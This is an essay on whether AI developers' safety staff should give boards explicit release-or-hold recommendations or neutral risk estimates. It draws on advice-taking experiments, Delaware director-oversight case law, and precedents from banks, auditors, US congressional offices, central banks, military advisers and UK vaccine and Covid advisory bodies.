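Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people for the dates of historical events. On average, participants moved only about 30% of the way from their first answers toward the advice, which is a weight of roughly 0.3. They also lost trust in an adviser who gave bad answers faster than they gained trust in one who gave good answers. Bailey and colleagues pooled more than a hundred data sets in *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* (2022) and found an average weight a little under 0.4. Averaging the estimates of two equally well-informed people would mean a weight of 0.5, so participants probably gave advice too little weight.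 A director whose staff know far more than she does should usually give their advice a weight well above 0.5 on questions of fact.

In the simplest of these experiments, the advice is only a number, without reasons, so people who move towards it must be relying to some extent on the adviser's judgement. This makes the experiments much better at detecting deference than the studies of real decisions.

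*Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) showed that many people keep their own answer on some questions and adopt the adviser's on others, rather than averaging the two. An average weight of 0.3 on advice could therefore mean that everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or that people adopt it completely three times in ten and otherwise ignore it. A board that must either release a model or hold it has less room for compromise, so the second pattern may be closer to what it does.

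Dalal and Bonaccio asked students to imagine decisions such as choosing a job, and to rate different types of advice. The students generally preferred information about the options, partly because it left them freer to decide for themselves. They also welcomed recommendations for a particular option, especially from an adviser who supplied information as well. These ratings measure what advice people like, which may not be what helps them decide well or what they follow.

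Recommendations can also backfire. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004), Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran four experiments on consumer choices and found that some people deliberately chose the opposite when an unsolicited recommendation contradicted their first impression. Psychologists call this "reactance", and it usually comes from feeling that someone is threatening one's freedom to choose. Safety staff could provoke it if they give unsolicited advice against a release the board already likes. The risk is smaller if the board requests a recommendation before every release, because it has then asked for the advice.

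### How much of this applies to a company board?

The FDA's 88% figure is a poor guide to how often a board will follow its safety staff. The FDA has its own reviewers who study each application, while most boards have no such team, so a board may have to rely on its advisers more. But the FDA's committees vote in public, and the agency can expect criticism if it overrules them. A board that overrules its staff in a private meeting faces less pressure to follow their advice. Nobody has measured either effect for AI releases.

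A fund that votes its shares on thousands of proposals has little reason to study each one, whereas directors decide on only a few major releases a year and may have to answer for the result. The 25-point effect is therefore a better guide to directors who open the memo an hour before the meeting than to directors who have spent a week on the test results. Even then, it is a change in the share of votes, not a 25% chance that a board will change its decision.

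The experiments on estimates apply best to the factual part of a release decision, such as whether the risk is 2% or 6%. They are a much weaker guide to how directors respond when staff recommend a different limit on acceptable risk, because there is no correct answer to check the recommendation against. The students had also made their own estimates first. A director who has never thought about the probability of a serious incident has no estimate of her own to average with the staff's 4%, so she may adopt their figure unchanged.

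In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Minson and Mueller found that people making estimates in pairs gave outside advice less weight than people working alone. If this holds for larger groups with real responsibilities, directors who have already agreed among themselves may be harder to persuade than any of them would be individually. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the participants weren't directors and their estimates didn't put anyone in danger.

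A company could measure deference on its own board. Each director would first read the findings without a recommendation and privately write down an estimate of the risk and a choice between release and hold. She would then read only the sentence containing the staff's recommendation and choose again. If she switched, it couldn't be because of new evidence or arguments, since the sentence contained none. She might still be right to switch, because the staff's judgement can be informative in itself. She would then read the staff's reasons and choose a third time, and any further change would be a sign that the reasons had persuaded her. With only a few releases a year, the company would need a long time to get a reliable average, but a single release would show how many directors switched after reading the recommendation alone.

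## Who answers for the decision when staff advised, and when they did not?

The directors answer for a release whatever form the advice took, but under Delaware law they seldom have to pay for a bad one. Courts consider whether the directors tried in good faith to stay informed and whether they knowingly ignored a clear warning, not whether the decision was wise. What staff told them is often the main evidence on both points.

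Delaware law matters because directors' duties usually depend on the state where their company is incorporated. Many US companies are incorporated in Delaware, including Anthropic and the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business.

### What does Delaware law ask of directors and officers?

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute "fully" protects a director who relies in good faith on information, opinions or reports from the company's officers, employees or outside experts. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), a director relying on an expert must do so in good faith and believe the advice is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. Because the section covers information as well as opinions, a director can rely on a figure of 4% given without a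 recommendation just as she can on "we recommend release". But the protection may be weaker than it sounds. Atkins (2014) argued in *Reliance by Directors* that the section, as courts were applying it, protected conscientious directors too little.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which goes back to the 1996 *Caremark* decision. They must try to set up a system that reports serious compliance problems to them, and they must not consciously ignore the "red flags" it turns up. To hold them liable, a plaintiff has to show more than carelessness. The plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. The *Caremark* court called this possibly the hardest theory in corporation law for a plaintiff to win on.

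In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to product safety. Three people died after Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety. The complaint also alleged that managers gave the board some favorable information but withheld important reports that were much less favorable. The court let the suit proceed because the board appeared to have made no effort to monitor food safety, the central safety issue for a company that made little except ice cream.

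Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a case about the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The stockholders alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first and the second, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). The court allowed most of the claims against the directors to proceed. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing, and the company created a board committee on aerospace safety. In both this case and Blue Bell, the courts decided only that the allegations were good enough for the suits to continue, and did not find any director liable.

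The court extended the oversight duty to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a suit against the company's head of human resources over sexual harassment. Officers must look out for red flags in their own area and deal with them or report them upward. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* notes that red flags include credible information that the company may be breaking the law. Officers, like directors, are liable for breaching this duty only if they acted in bad faith.

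All of these were "derivative" suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. Someone injured by a model can't bring one, though she may be able to sue the company under other laws. Under Delaware corporate law, then, directors answer for a release to the company's stockholders, not to the public. This is true even in a public benefit corporation, where only stockholders can sue to make directors weigh the public benefit, and if the company is private, they need at least 2% of the shares to do so.

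### If staff recommend release and harm follows

Suppose the staff put the risk at 2% and recommend release, and the model then causes a serious incident. The directors are in a strong position because they relied on employees whose job was to measure the risk, and a court would presume their good faith even without the recommendation. A director would lose the protection that comes from relying on the advice if she knew something that made it unreliable, for example that the monitoring system had failed its last test. She would also find it hard to justify relying on the safety team's view of whether the release was legal.

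These cases also pose little legal risk to staff who made an honest mistake. Most safety researchers aren't officers, and an officer who gets an estimate wrong hasn't acted in bad faith. Staff who make such mistakes are more likely to lose their jobs or influence.

Advisers who mislead a board can fare much worse. Litigation over the sale of Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, prompted Atkins's article. The company's investment bank, RBC, had advised the board without disclosing how hard it was trying to win business financing the buyer. The directors settled, but the court ordered RBC to pay about $76 million for its part in their breach of duty, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2015. RBC was an outside firm with a conflict of interest, so the case is a poor guide to what might happen to an employee, but it shows that an adviser can pay more than the people who made the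 decision.

### If the board overrules a recommendation to hold

Suppose the staff report 4% and recommend holding, the board releases because its own limit is 6%, and an incident follows. The directors can still say they relied on the figure, but not on the recommendation. A stockholder would argue that the recommendation was a red flag.

The best recent guide is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), about a later accident. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers hadn't reinstalled four bolts. Stockholders pointed to dozens of reports the board had read about defective parts, inexperienced workers and poor records. The court dismissed the suit in August 2026. It held that a red flag must be a sign that the company is breaking the law or otherwise heading for a "corporate trauma", and must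 make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies the directors consciously disregarded their duty.

The court also separated business risk, which directors may weigh as they see fit, from legal risk. Directors may not knowingly break the law. In the invented case, the outcome could therefore depend on how the memo is worded. If it reads "we would hold, because 4% is too high", the board can treat it as one view of a business risk and approve the release. If it reads "release at 4% would breach the safety framework we published", the board has a legal problem, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Staff who think a release would break a rule should name the rule, because directors are much freer to override a general objection.

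The law is unsettled for a release that is legal but very dangerous. A "corporate trauma" needn't involve a crime, so a warning of mass casualties might count as a red flag. But the Boeing ruling also cites a 2022 decision in which the judge observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though the judge could imagine an extreme exception. Releasing a model after staff had predicted thousands of deaths might be one.

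The overruled staff are in the safest position because they reported what they knew to the people entitled to decide. The exception is an officer who believes the release is illegal and helps to carry it out anyway.

### If staff stay neutral

Directors don't lose their protection when staff give them a neutral memo, and they may be less exposed than if staff had recommended a hold. One problem in the 2026 Boeing case was "stamping", in which employees wrongly certified that they had completed a manufacturing step. According to a 2023 report, the problem had been steady since 2021 and efforts to fix it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But the report also described those efforts at length. The Delaware Court of Chancery viewed stamping as a risk that management was working on, and remarked that the reports did not disclose a need for the board to act.

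Staff who recommend a hold do tell the board to act. Their recommendation wouldn't automatically be a red flag, because the court would look at the danger as well as the wording. As Boeing's defendants argued, "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Still, directors who had read "we recommend that the board hold the model" could hardly claim they didn't know that staff wanted them to intervene. A company lawyer concerned mainly with the directors' liability might therefore prefer neutral memos, for reasons unrelated to the board's right to choose.

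None of these rulings requires staff to recommend anything. But the McDonald's ruling treats officers as agents of the company, who must disclose relevant information if they should know that it may affect the board's decision. A failed test clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the staff's opinion does, but a careful head of safety would mention it.

### If staff know of a danger and don't report it

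Suppose the staff know that the monitoring system failed its last test but don't tell the board, and the board releases the model. The directors' protection depends on what they did beforehand. If they had a reasonable reporting system and no cause for suspicion, they may rely in good faith even on an officer who was failing at his job. *Marchand v. Barnhill* cites a suit against the directors of General Motors over a system for reporting risks to the board that the plaintiffs thought should have been better. Although people had died, the court dismissed the suit because GM had such a system. In *Marchand* itself, Blue Bell's directors didn't know about the listeria reports either, but their ignorance counted against them because they had set up no system for learning of such reports.

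Silence is the worst choice for staff in principle, though the threat has been modest in practice so far. The McDonald's ruling covers officers who deliberately hide a red flag. The stockholders accused the McDonald's executive, David Fairhurst, of harassing employees himself, which made bad faith unusually easy to infer, but the case against him never reached trial. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the whole suit on 1 March 2023. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, the stockholders hadn't first asked the board to sue Fairhurst, so they had to show that asking would have been futile. The 2021 Boeing case also ended early for the officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* explains, although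 most of the claims against the directors went ahead.

The board normally decides whether to sue an officer, so a head of safety who hides a danger has most to fear from the directors she misled. It is unsettled how far below the rank of officer the oversight duty extends. Ordinary employees owe their employer some duties as its agents, but the usual penalty for breaking them is dismissal.

### How do banks, auditors and lawyers divide the responsibility?

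Other advisers inside companies have written rules for this problem, and the rules mostly let them object without letting them decide.

The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the European Union, says in its *Guidelines on internal governance* (2021) that a bank's head of risk should be able to challenge decisions by managers and by the management body. The bank should formally document the grounds for any objection. It may also let the head of risk veto decisions, such as approval of a large loan, but only those made below the management body, and it should specify what the veto covers and how managers can appeal. The business units, and ultimately the management body, remain accountable for the decision. An AI company that copied these rules could let its head of safety block a product team's release, subject to appeal. The board could still release the model,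 but the company would record her reasons for objecting.

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. The Institute of Internal Auditors, their professional body, says they shouldn't set the organisation's appetite for risk or decide how it responds to risks. In the invented case, an auditor couldn't choose the 6% limit or hold the model. But if the chief auditor thinks managers have accepted more risk than the organisation can tolerate, the institute's standards require her to raise it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board, though not to resolve it herself. This is a useful precedent for safety staff, because the auditor must tell the board that she thinks a risk is too high even though she has no say over the outcome.

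Company lawyers go further and routinely recommend decisions. The American Bar Association's model rules require candid advice and allow a lawyer to raise moral and social considerations. Under US securities rules in force since 2003, a lawyer who represents a listed company before the securities regulator and finds evidence of a material violation must tell the chief legal officer. If the response isn't appropriate, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. Without evidence of a violation, a lawyer who thought 4% was too risky could say so, but she wouldn't have to take it to the board.

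*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013) examines whether strong internal advisers prevent losses. It scores the strength and independence of the risk function at large US bank holding companies, using measures such as whether the bank has a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

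This is encouraging, but it isn't good evidence that the risk officer's standing made the loans safer. A bank whose directors dislike risk will probably both pay its risk officer well and make safer loans, and the loans might have been just as safe without the officer. The study compared banks with similar characteristics and followed the same banks over time, which removes some of these differences but not a change of attitude that affected both the risk function and the lending. The index also measures the officer's standing, not the form of her advice, so it doesn't show whether the successful risk officers recommended decisions or only reported figures.

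### Do people blame a board less when someone advised it?

Directors also care what the public, the press and their investors think of them. Experiments suggest that people can shift blame surprisingly easily.

In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), third parties could punish a player who kept money from a poorer one. They punished less when the transaction went through an intermediary, even though using the intermediary left the poorest player with less. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) let one player choose between a fair split and an unfair one, or leave the choice to a second player. If the second player chose the unfair split, the losers mostly punished that player and were more lenient toward the first.

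Both experiments concern acting through someone else, but a board that listens to a recommendation still makes the decision itself. Coffman and Alexander Gotthard-Real tested advice directly in *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions* (2019). Advice to act selfishly substantially reduced the punishment for doing so, even though everyone knew that the advisers had an incentive to tell decision-makers what they wanted to hear. The advice made the selfish act look less wrong and seems to have made it look more necessary. There was some sign that selfish decision-makers behaved worse when they had advisers.

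In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could give up some of their own money to punish real decision-makers, some of whom had been advised to be selfish or generous. Evaluators punished selfish behavior less when it followed selfish advice than when it followed no advice, and they punished it most when the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI system made no difference to the punishment.

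Hanson, Starr and colleagues asked 555 people about human and robot advisers in moral dilemmas. Participants blamed the advisers about as much as if the advisers had made the decision themselves. In a second experiment, with 1,326 people, participants penalised decision-makers for ignoring moral advice. Staff who recommend a release can therefore expect a share of the public blame if it goes wrong, even though a court would probably not hold them responsible.

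These results are a rough guide at best. Releasing a model at a 4% risk is less plainly selfish than keeping someone else's money, and a board's decision involves much higher stakes. Leib and colleagues compared advice with no advice, so their experiment can't show whether a board would get more leniency after a recommendation than after a neutral report.

### Does a recommendation give the board an excuse or a record to answer?

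Who answers for the decision depends on what staff recommend. If they recommend release, the board can use their advice as an excuse, but if they recommend holding and the board releases anyway, it must justify going against advice that is on record.

Being able to say "our safety team recommended it" helps directors more in public than in court. Delaware judges already presume good faith, and section 141(e) covers neutral reports too, so a favorable recommendation adds little to the directors' legal defence. But if other people react like the subjects in these experiments, the recommendation could spare the board a good deal of criticism, even if everyone suspects that the team was under pressure to agree. This excuse can also favor safety, because directors who hold back a profitable model may find it easier to justify the decision to investors if they can say that their staff advised it.

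The value of the record depends on who can read it. The evaluators in the experiment by Leib and colleagues knew what advice the decision-maker had ignored, but the public doesn't normally see a board memo. Stockholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect minutes and board materials, as the plaintiffs did in the Blue Bell case and the later Boeing case. According to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), the court found it reasonable to infer that exculpatory information missing from the documents "does not exist". Directors who overrule their staff for a good reason but don't record it may therefore appear to have had no good reason.

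Directors who understand this may try to limit the record by asking for the staff's view by telephone, or by having the memo sent through the company's lawyers in the hope of keeping it confidential. Legal privilege covers legal advice, so a test result isn't privileged just because a lawyer received a copy. Neutral advice is a partial safeguard, because the board also has to explain a written figure of 4%. But a recommendation to hold adds evidence that the people who knew most about the risk thought it was too high, and a board can't easily dismiss that later as hindsight.

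The record that a recommendation leaves is therefore a good reason to let staff recommend, but only if the board can't choose which releases get a recommendation. Otherwise, directors could ask for one when they expect staff to say "release" and request neutral advice when they expect "hold". They would then have an excuse if a release went badly, and would avoid a record that staff had advised against it. This is another reason to settle on one form of advice before anyone sees the test results.

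## Which government advisers recommend, and which stay neutral?

Government advisers usually recommend a decision when the goal is already settled and stay neutral when the people they advise still disagree about it. There are exceptions, and neutrality has protected advisers less than its supporters hoped.

### Why does one office of Congress recommend and another not?

The Congressional Budget Office estimates what proposed US laws would cost. It produces hundreds of these estimates and dozens of reports a year, but makes no policy recommendations (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). When it studies ways to reduce the deficit, it lists the options, estimates what each would save, gives arguments for and against, and leaves the choice to Congress, whose 535 members disagree about many things. The options memo in the invented case takes the same approach.

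The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also works for Congress, but it audits federal programs and recommends changes. It then checks whether agencies make those changes, and reports that they carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. As with the FDA and its committees, a high rate of agreement doesn't show how much the advice influenced the decisions.

The difference fits the questions the two offices answer. An auditor normally starts from a goal that Congress has written into law. If the law tells an agency to inspect every plant once a year and it inspects only half of them, the auditor can recommend more inspections without choosing the goal herself. A budget analyst who studies a tax cut has no agreed goal to start from, because the parties disagree about whether to cut taxes at all. Following the same logic, GAO usually lists policy options when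 it assesses a new technology and states that they are not recommendations.

If the board has already set a limit on risk, safety staff who recommend holding back a model are like the auditor. If it hasn't, they are more like a budget analyst who tells Congress to reject a tax cut.

### Did neutrality buy credibility or survival?

Joyce (2016), a professor of public policy, attributes the Congressional Budget Office's credibility partly to its decision to make no recommendations. He also credits its skilled staff and its willingness to criticize presidents' optimistic projections, even when its director came from the president's party. These explanations are hard to separate, since the office has never tried making recommendations. This willingness to criticize the director's own party may have mattered more than neutrality, because it makes an adviser hard to dismiss as partisan.

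Neutrality hasn't kept the office out of political fights. In 2017 it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance within a decade. Some Republicans then tried to abolish the division that prepares its cost estimates, but the House rejected the proposal. The estimate was damaging even though the office had made no recommendation. Directors who want to release a model may resent a 4% estimate as much as a recommendation to hold.

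The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from the 1970s on subjects such as missile defence, listed options in its reports without choosing between them. Its board was made up of senators and representatives, with equal numbers from each party. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the office became neutral to survive, because it depended on committees and parties with opposing interests. But in 1995 a new Republican majority closed it while looking for savings in Congress's own budget.

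The same Congress cut GAO's budget by about a quarter but didn't close it. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, shortly after it found that the Trump administration was illegally withholding money Congress had approved. GAO kept roughly the same budget. As with the health bill, the trouble followed a finding rather than a recommendation.

One neutral office survived and another didn't, while an office that makes recommendations has survived two serious attempts to shrink it. These are very few cases, but Congress's need for each office's work may explain them better than neutrality does. Congress can't easily run its budget process without cost estimates, but it could pass laws without the Office of Technology Assessment's studies, which often took a year or more. A rule that the board must see a safety team's findings before a release would therefore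 probably protect the team better than a promise never to recommend anything.

### What did Louis Fisher object to?

The Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from members of Congress, also avoids recommendations. In early 2006 Louis Fisher, a specialist in the separation of powers and one of its best-known analysts, challenged its idea of neutrality. A political scientist who wrote in his support called him "a national treasure", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service* (2006).

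Fisher wrote a memo calling the agency's policy "incoherent" because it advocated neutrality and suppressed its researchers' analytical skills. McArdle (2006) reported in the newspaper *Roll Call* that the director, Daniel Mulhollan, ordered him to apologise by the end of the week. Fisher indicated that he would not. He and his managers also disagreed over interviews and articles in which he criticised the White House under his own name. He said they had punished him for the criticism. They said they were protecting the agency's reputation for objectivity, according to *Expert on Congress's Power Claims He Was Muzzled for Faulting Bush*, a newspaper story reprinted by History News Network. He moved to the Law Library of Congress in March 2006 and worked there until 2010, according to a brief in *Morris Davis v. James Billington, et al*.

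The memo raises the harder question for safety staff. Suppose a member of Congress asks whether the president may start a military operation without Congress's approval, and the analyst concludes from the precedents that he may not. If she writes only that some lawyers say yes and others say no, she favors neither party but withholds her answer. By the definitions used here, that is silence about a finding, because she could give her conclusion without telling Congress what to do about the operation.

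The managers had reason to worry, since a conclusion about the president's powers usually helps one party, and members of the other may stop trusting the people who reached it. But the Congressional Budget Office also publishes conclusions that help one party, and Congress still relies on it. This suggests that neutral advisers can tell decision-makers what they found without recommending a decision.

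A promise of neutrality can limit what staff say outside work. In 2009 Mulhollan fired Morris Davis, a division chief and former Guantanamo prosecutor, after Davis criticised military commissions in a newspaper article. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*, the Library of Congress's general counsel said Davis had departed from the service's norms by engaging in public controversy, even as a private citizen. A company that promises its board a neutral safety team may likewise be tempted to police what its members say elsewhere.

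### Do central bankers want options or one answer?

The Federal Reserve and the Reserve Bank of Australia do much the same job, but their staffs long advised in different ways. Before each meeting, Federal Reserve staff have typically given the committee that sets interest rates about three draft decisions, labelled A, B and C. Option A usually makes borrowing easier than B does, and C makes it harder. The staff present the arguments for each option but don't formally recommend one.

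The staff draft the options in consultation with the chair, and the committee usually adopts something close to B, the middle option. Members who know this can treat B as an implicit recommendation, which makes the list less neutral than it looks. If a safety memo offers full release, release to vetted customers and a three-month hold, directors could likewise take the middle option as a recommendation, even if the staff didn't intend one.

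Staff at the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) long gave its board a paper with a single recommendation. Six of the nine board members were part-timers from outside the bank, and they had little analysis of their own to challenge the recommendation. The RBA Review (2023), which the Australian government commissioned, concluded that the framework for monetary policy was fundamentally sound, but that decisions should draw on more expertise and on processes that encouraged "deeper contestability of ideas".

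A board can discuss alternatives even if its staff recommend only one. Bragg (2023), in *RBA justifies July pause, says current cash rate is 'clearly restrictive'*, reported that the Australian board had again weighed two options, raising the rate to 4.35% or leaving it at 4.10%. That meeting took place before the main changes took effect. But we can't tell from the minutes how well an outside member could have argued for the option that staff opposed.

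The review of the Reserve Bank of Australia made 51 recommendations, and the bank moved from 11 meetings a year to eight from 2024 (Lowe 2023, *Governor's Foreword*). In *The Reserve Bank Review and Monetary Policy*, Philip Lowe, then the governor, said that longer meetings would leave more time for alternative policies and risks. The board would also hear directly from more of the staff and could more easily ask them for work on particular topics. These changes do not prevent staff from recommending a rate.

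In March 2025 a new Monetary Policy Board took over setting interest rates and began publishing its vote counts. That July it split 6–3 over leaving the rate unchanged. Members now disagree openly, but the old board didn't publish its votes, so it's hard to know how much the level of disagreement has changed. It is also much too early to say whether the decisions are better, because that would require guessing what the old board would have done.

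The Federal Reserve's committee includes the presidents of regional banks, who have their own economists, so they would be well equipped to challenge a single staff recommendation. Australia's outside members were not well equipped to do this, and most company directors aren't either. A board in that position could still let staff say which option they prefer, but also ask for a second option and the best case for it, and question the people who did the analysis.

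### Should generals give their "best military advice"?

American generals recommend decisions, and many call their recommendations "best military advice". James Golby, an army major and political scientist, and Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, criticised the phrase in *Why “Best Military Advice” is Bad for the Military—and Worse for Civilians* (2018). According to the Niskanen Center's summary, they argue that the term is poorly defined and has no basis in statute, military doctrine or professional norms.

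Golby and Karlin worry partly about how officers arrive at the advice. If officers settle on one position among themselves before presenting it to the president, he can accept or reject it but has little part in shaping it. The word "best" also makes any other choice sound inferior. Golby and Karlin prefer a continuing discussion in which civilians and officers work out goals and options together.

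The conditional memo in the invented case could have the same problem. Directors may not know what risk they will accept until they have discussed the alternatives, so one conversation might help them more than a polished memo.

The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) argues that officers must keep earning civilians' trust and that their advice must change as political conditions do. An adviser who works closely with a president and knows the politics can offer options the president might use. But he can also guess what the president wants to hear and may say that instead, like the "yes men" in Prendergast's model.

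In *The Right to Be Right* (2011), the political scientist Peter Feaver described a deeper disagreement. One camp thinks civilians should defer to officers on military questions, and the other thinks civilians should question officers' advice closely and overrule it when they see fit. Feaver examined President George W. Bush's decision to send more than 20,000 extra troops to Iraq in 2007, despite the doubts of his commander there and of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the military services. Bush heard their objections and addressed one by agreeing to enlarge the Army and the Marines.

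So a recommendation can improve a decision even when the decider rejects it. But Feaver worked on the White House staff during these debates, and people still disagree about how much the extra troops contributed to the later fall in violence.

Some officers and scholars think generals should resign if a president overrules them on something grave enough. Golby took a different view in a journal issue with commentaries by Feaver, Cartwright and colleagues (2015). He thought it was more useful to ask whether officers had given candid advice before the decision, and he feared they would lose civilians' trust if they made a habit of resigning publicly.

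### Were the Joint Chiefs silent over Vietnam?

In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), H. R. McMaster, an army officer who later became national security adviser, described the best-known case of military advisers failing to speak up. He argued that in 1964 and 1965 the Joint Chiefs expected President Johnson's policy of gradual escalation in Vietnam to fail, but didn't give him their full assessment. They also left Congress with a misleading picture of what the war would require. Rivalry between the services made it hard for them to agree on an alternative, and each hoped to gain something by going along.

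Military leaders were sometimes candid about the Vietnam War. In July 1965 the head of the Marines, Wallace Greene, told President Johnson that it would take five years and 500,000 troops. Johnson still escalated. In *Masters of War* (1996), the historian Robert Buzzanco found that many officers had expressed doubts about the war, and argued that military leaders were also manoeuvring to avoid blame. The chiefs mostly wanted to use more force sooner, which might have failed too. So more candour might not have improved the policy, but it would have given Congress a better basis for judging it.

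Richard Kohn, a historian of civil–military relations, complained that many officers misread McMaster's book to mean that the chiefs should have obstructed the policy or resigned. Kohn thought it supported only frank advice to their civilian superiors and honest answers to Congress.

Congress could have used an estimate of 500,000 troops even if the chiefs had stayed neutral on whether to fight the war. Their silence about the estimate did more damage than withholding a recommendation would have done.

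Under US law since 1986, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is the president's principal military adviser, but another chief who disagrees may submit a separate opinion, which the chairman must normally present along with his own. OpenAI's published rules have no similar provision for dissent within its Safety Advisory Group.

### Why did two groups of UK vaccine advisers reach different answers?

In 2021 the UK regulator approved Covid-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. Health ministers still had to decide whether to offer them to healthy children. They first asked the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), a group of independent experts, for advice.

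The committee's interim advice in July was inconclusive. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, said its members were "sitting on the fence", according to a record read out at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). He wanted them to decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

In September, JCVI (2021) estimated that a million first doses would prevent about 87 hospital admissions, including two or three to intensive care, and cause between 3 and 17 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. These cases were usually mild, but their long-term effects were not yet known. The committee judged the benefits "marginally greater" than the known harms, but considered the margin too small to support offering the vaccine to every healthy child in the age group.

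The committee thus required the benefit to do more than merely exceed the harm. It said this was because the UK public puts a higher relative value on safety than on benefits in childhood immunisation. The committee cited no survey for this value judgement, but it stated the judgement openly, so a minister who thought the public felt differently could have challenged it.

The committee also said that the effects on education were outside its remit, and suggested asking the chief medical officers of the four UK nations. Ten days later, the UK Chief Medical Officers' *Universal vaccination of children and young people aged 12 to 15 years* (2021) recommended one dose for everyone in the age group. The officers accepted the committee's figures but also considered the harm that missed schooling does to children's health, which they thought vaccination would probably reduce. They said they had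 counted only benefits to the children themselves, and they left wider social questions to ministers.

The two groups disagreed about the action because they counted different consequences, not because they disagreed about the medical estimates. This can easily happen in a company, where safety staff who count only the risk of an incident may recommend holding back a model, while colleagues who also count what customers would lose recommend releasing it. A board can understand both recommendations only if each team states what it left out.

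The referral took little extra time, and Sajid Javid, the health secretary, told the Inquiry he didn't recall being particularly concerned about it. But he was under "immense" pressure from the prime minister, Boris Johnson, to vaccinate children faster. Javid said he mostly ignored the pressure, and accepted the chief medical officers' recommendation because he found their reasoning well balanced.

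He described a later decision differently. In February 2022 the committee recommended a "non-urgent" offer to children aged 5 to 11. Javid was reluctant, with some reason. His department's paper advised him to accept the recommendation, but warned that vaccinating these children was unlikely to bring significant benefits against the current wave of infections. It also mentioned the option of waiting until the threat increased.

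Javid accepted anyway. He told the Inquiry that it would have been very hard to ignore the committee, and that his job was to act on expert advice, not on what he thought was right. This is unusually direct evidence that someone with the power to decide deferred to experts. It isn't conclusive, because the prime minister was pressing for the same outcome and Javid was explaining himself three years later. He also thought the case was finely balanced, and it is easier to defer to experts when you have only a weak preference.

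### What did the Covid-19 Inquiry conclude about advice?

During the pandemic, most scientific advice reached the UK government through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE advised on science but did not make policy. Its minutes normally gave ministers one consensus view, following a 2010 review that called for "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

Hallett (2025), the Inquiry's chair, heard opposing opinions on giving ministers a single view. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on one of the subgroups, thought it gave ministers too few options and steered policy down a particular route. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, feared that if ministers heard several opinions, they would ask the two most senior advisers which one to believe, and so end up relying on one person's view.

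Hallett judged the consensus approach effective on balance, but wanted the group to record in future minutes how confident it was and to explain its uncertainties. She also thought a list of options with advice on each would be useful, and didn't regard this as policymaking, which remains the ministers' job. Companies could do the same, with safety staff giving the board one agreed risk estimate, a statement of how sure they are, and several options.

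Even advisers who avoid recommending policy may shape their work around what they think is politically acceptable. John Edmunds, who helped model the epidemic, told the Inquiry that his subgroup had been slow to examine lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Hallett blamed the lack of clearly stated objectives and "red lines" from the government. If ministers had told the scientists what they would and wouldn't consider, the scientists would have had less reason to guess.

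The advice itself was also criticised. According to BBC News, the Inquiry found that attempts to contain the virus had failed by 12 March 2020, but scientists hadn't advised a change because they didn't know how far the virus had spread. Whitty also didn't want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. That is a diplomatic concern as well as a medical one, so a minister would need to know that it had influenced the advice.

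Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase suggested that scientists had decided the policy, which they had no authority to do. It also gave ministers the kind of excuse that a board gets from a favorable recommendation.

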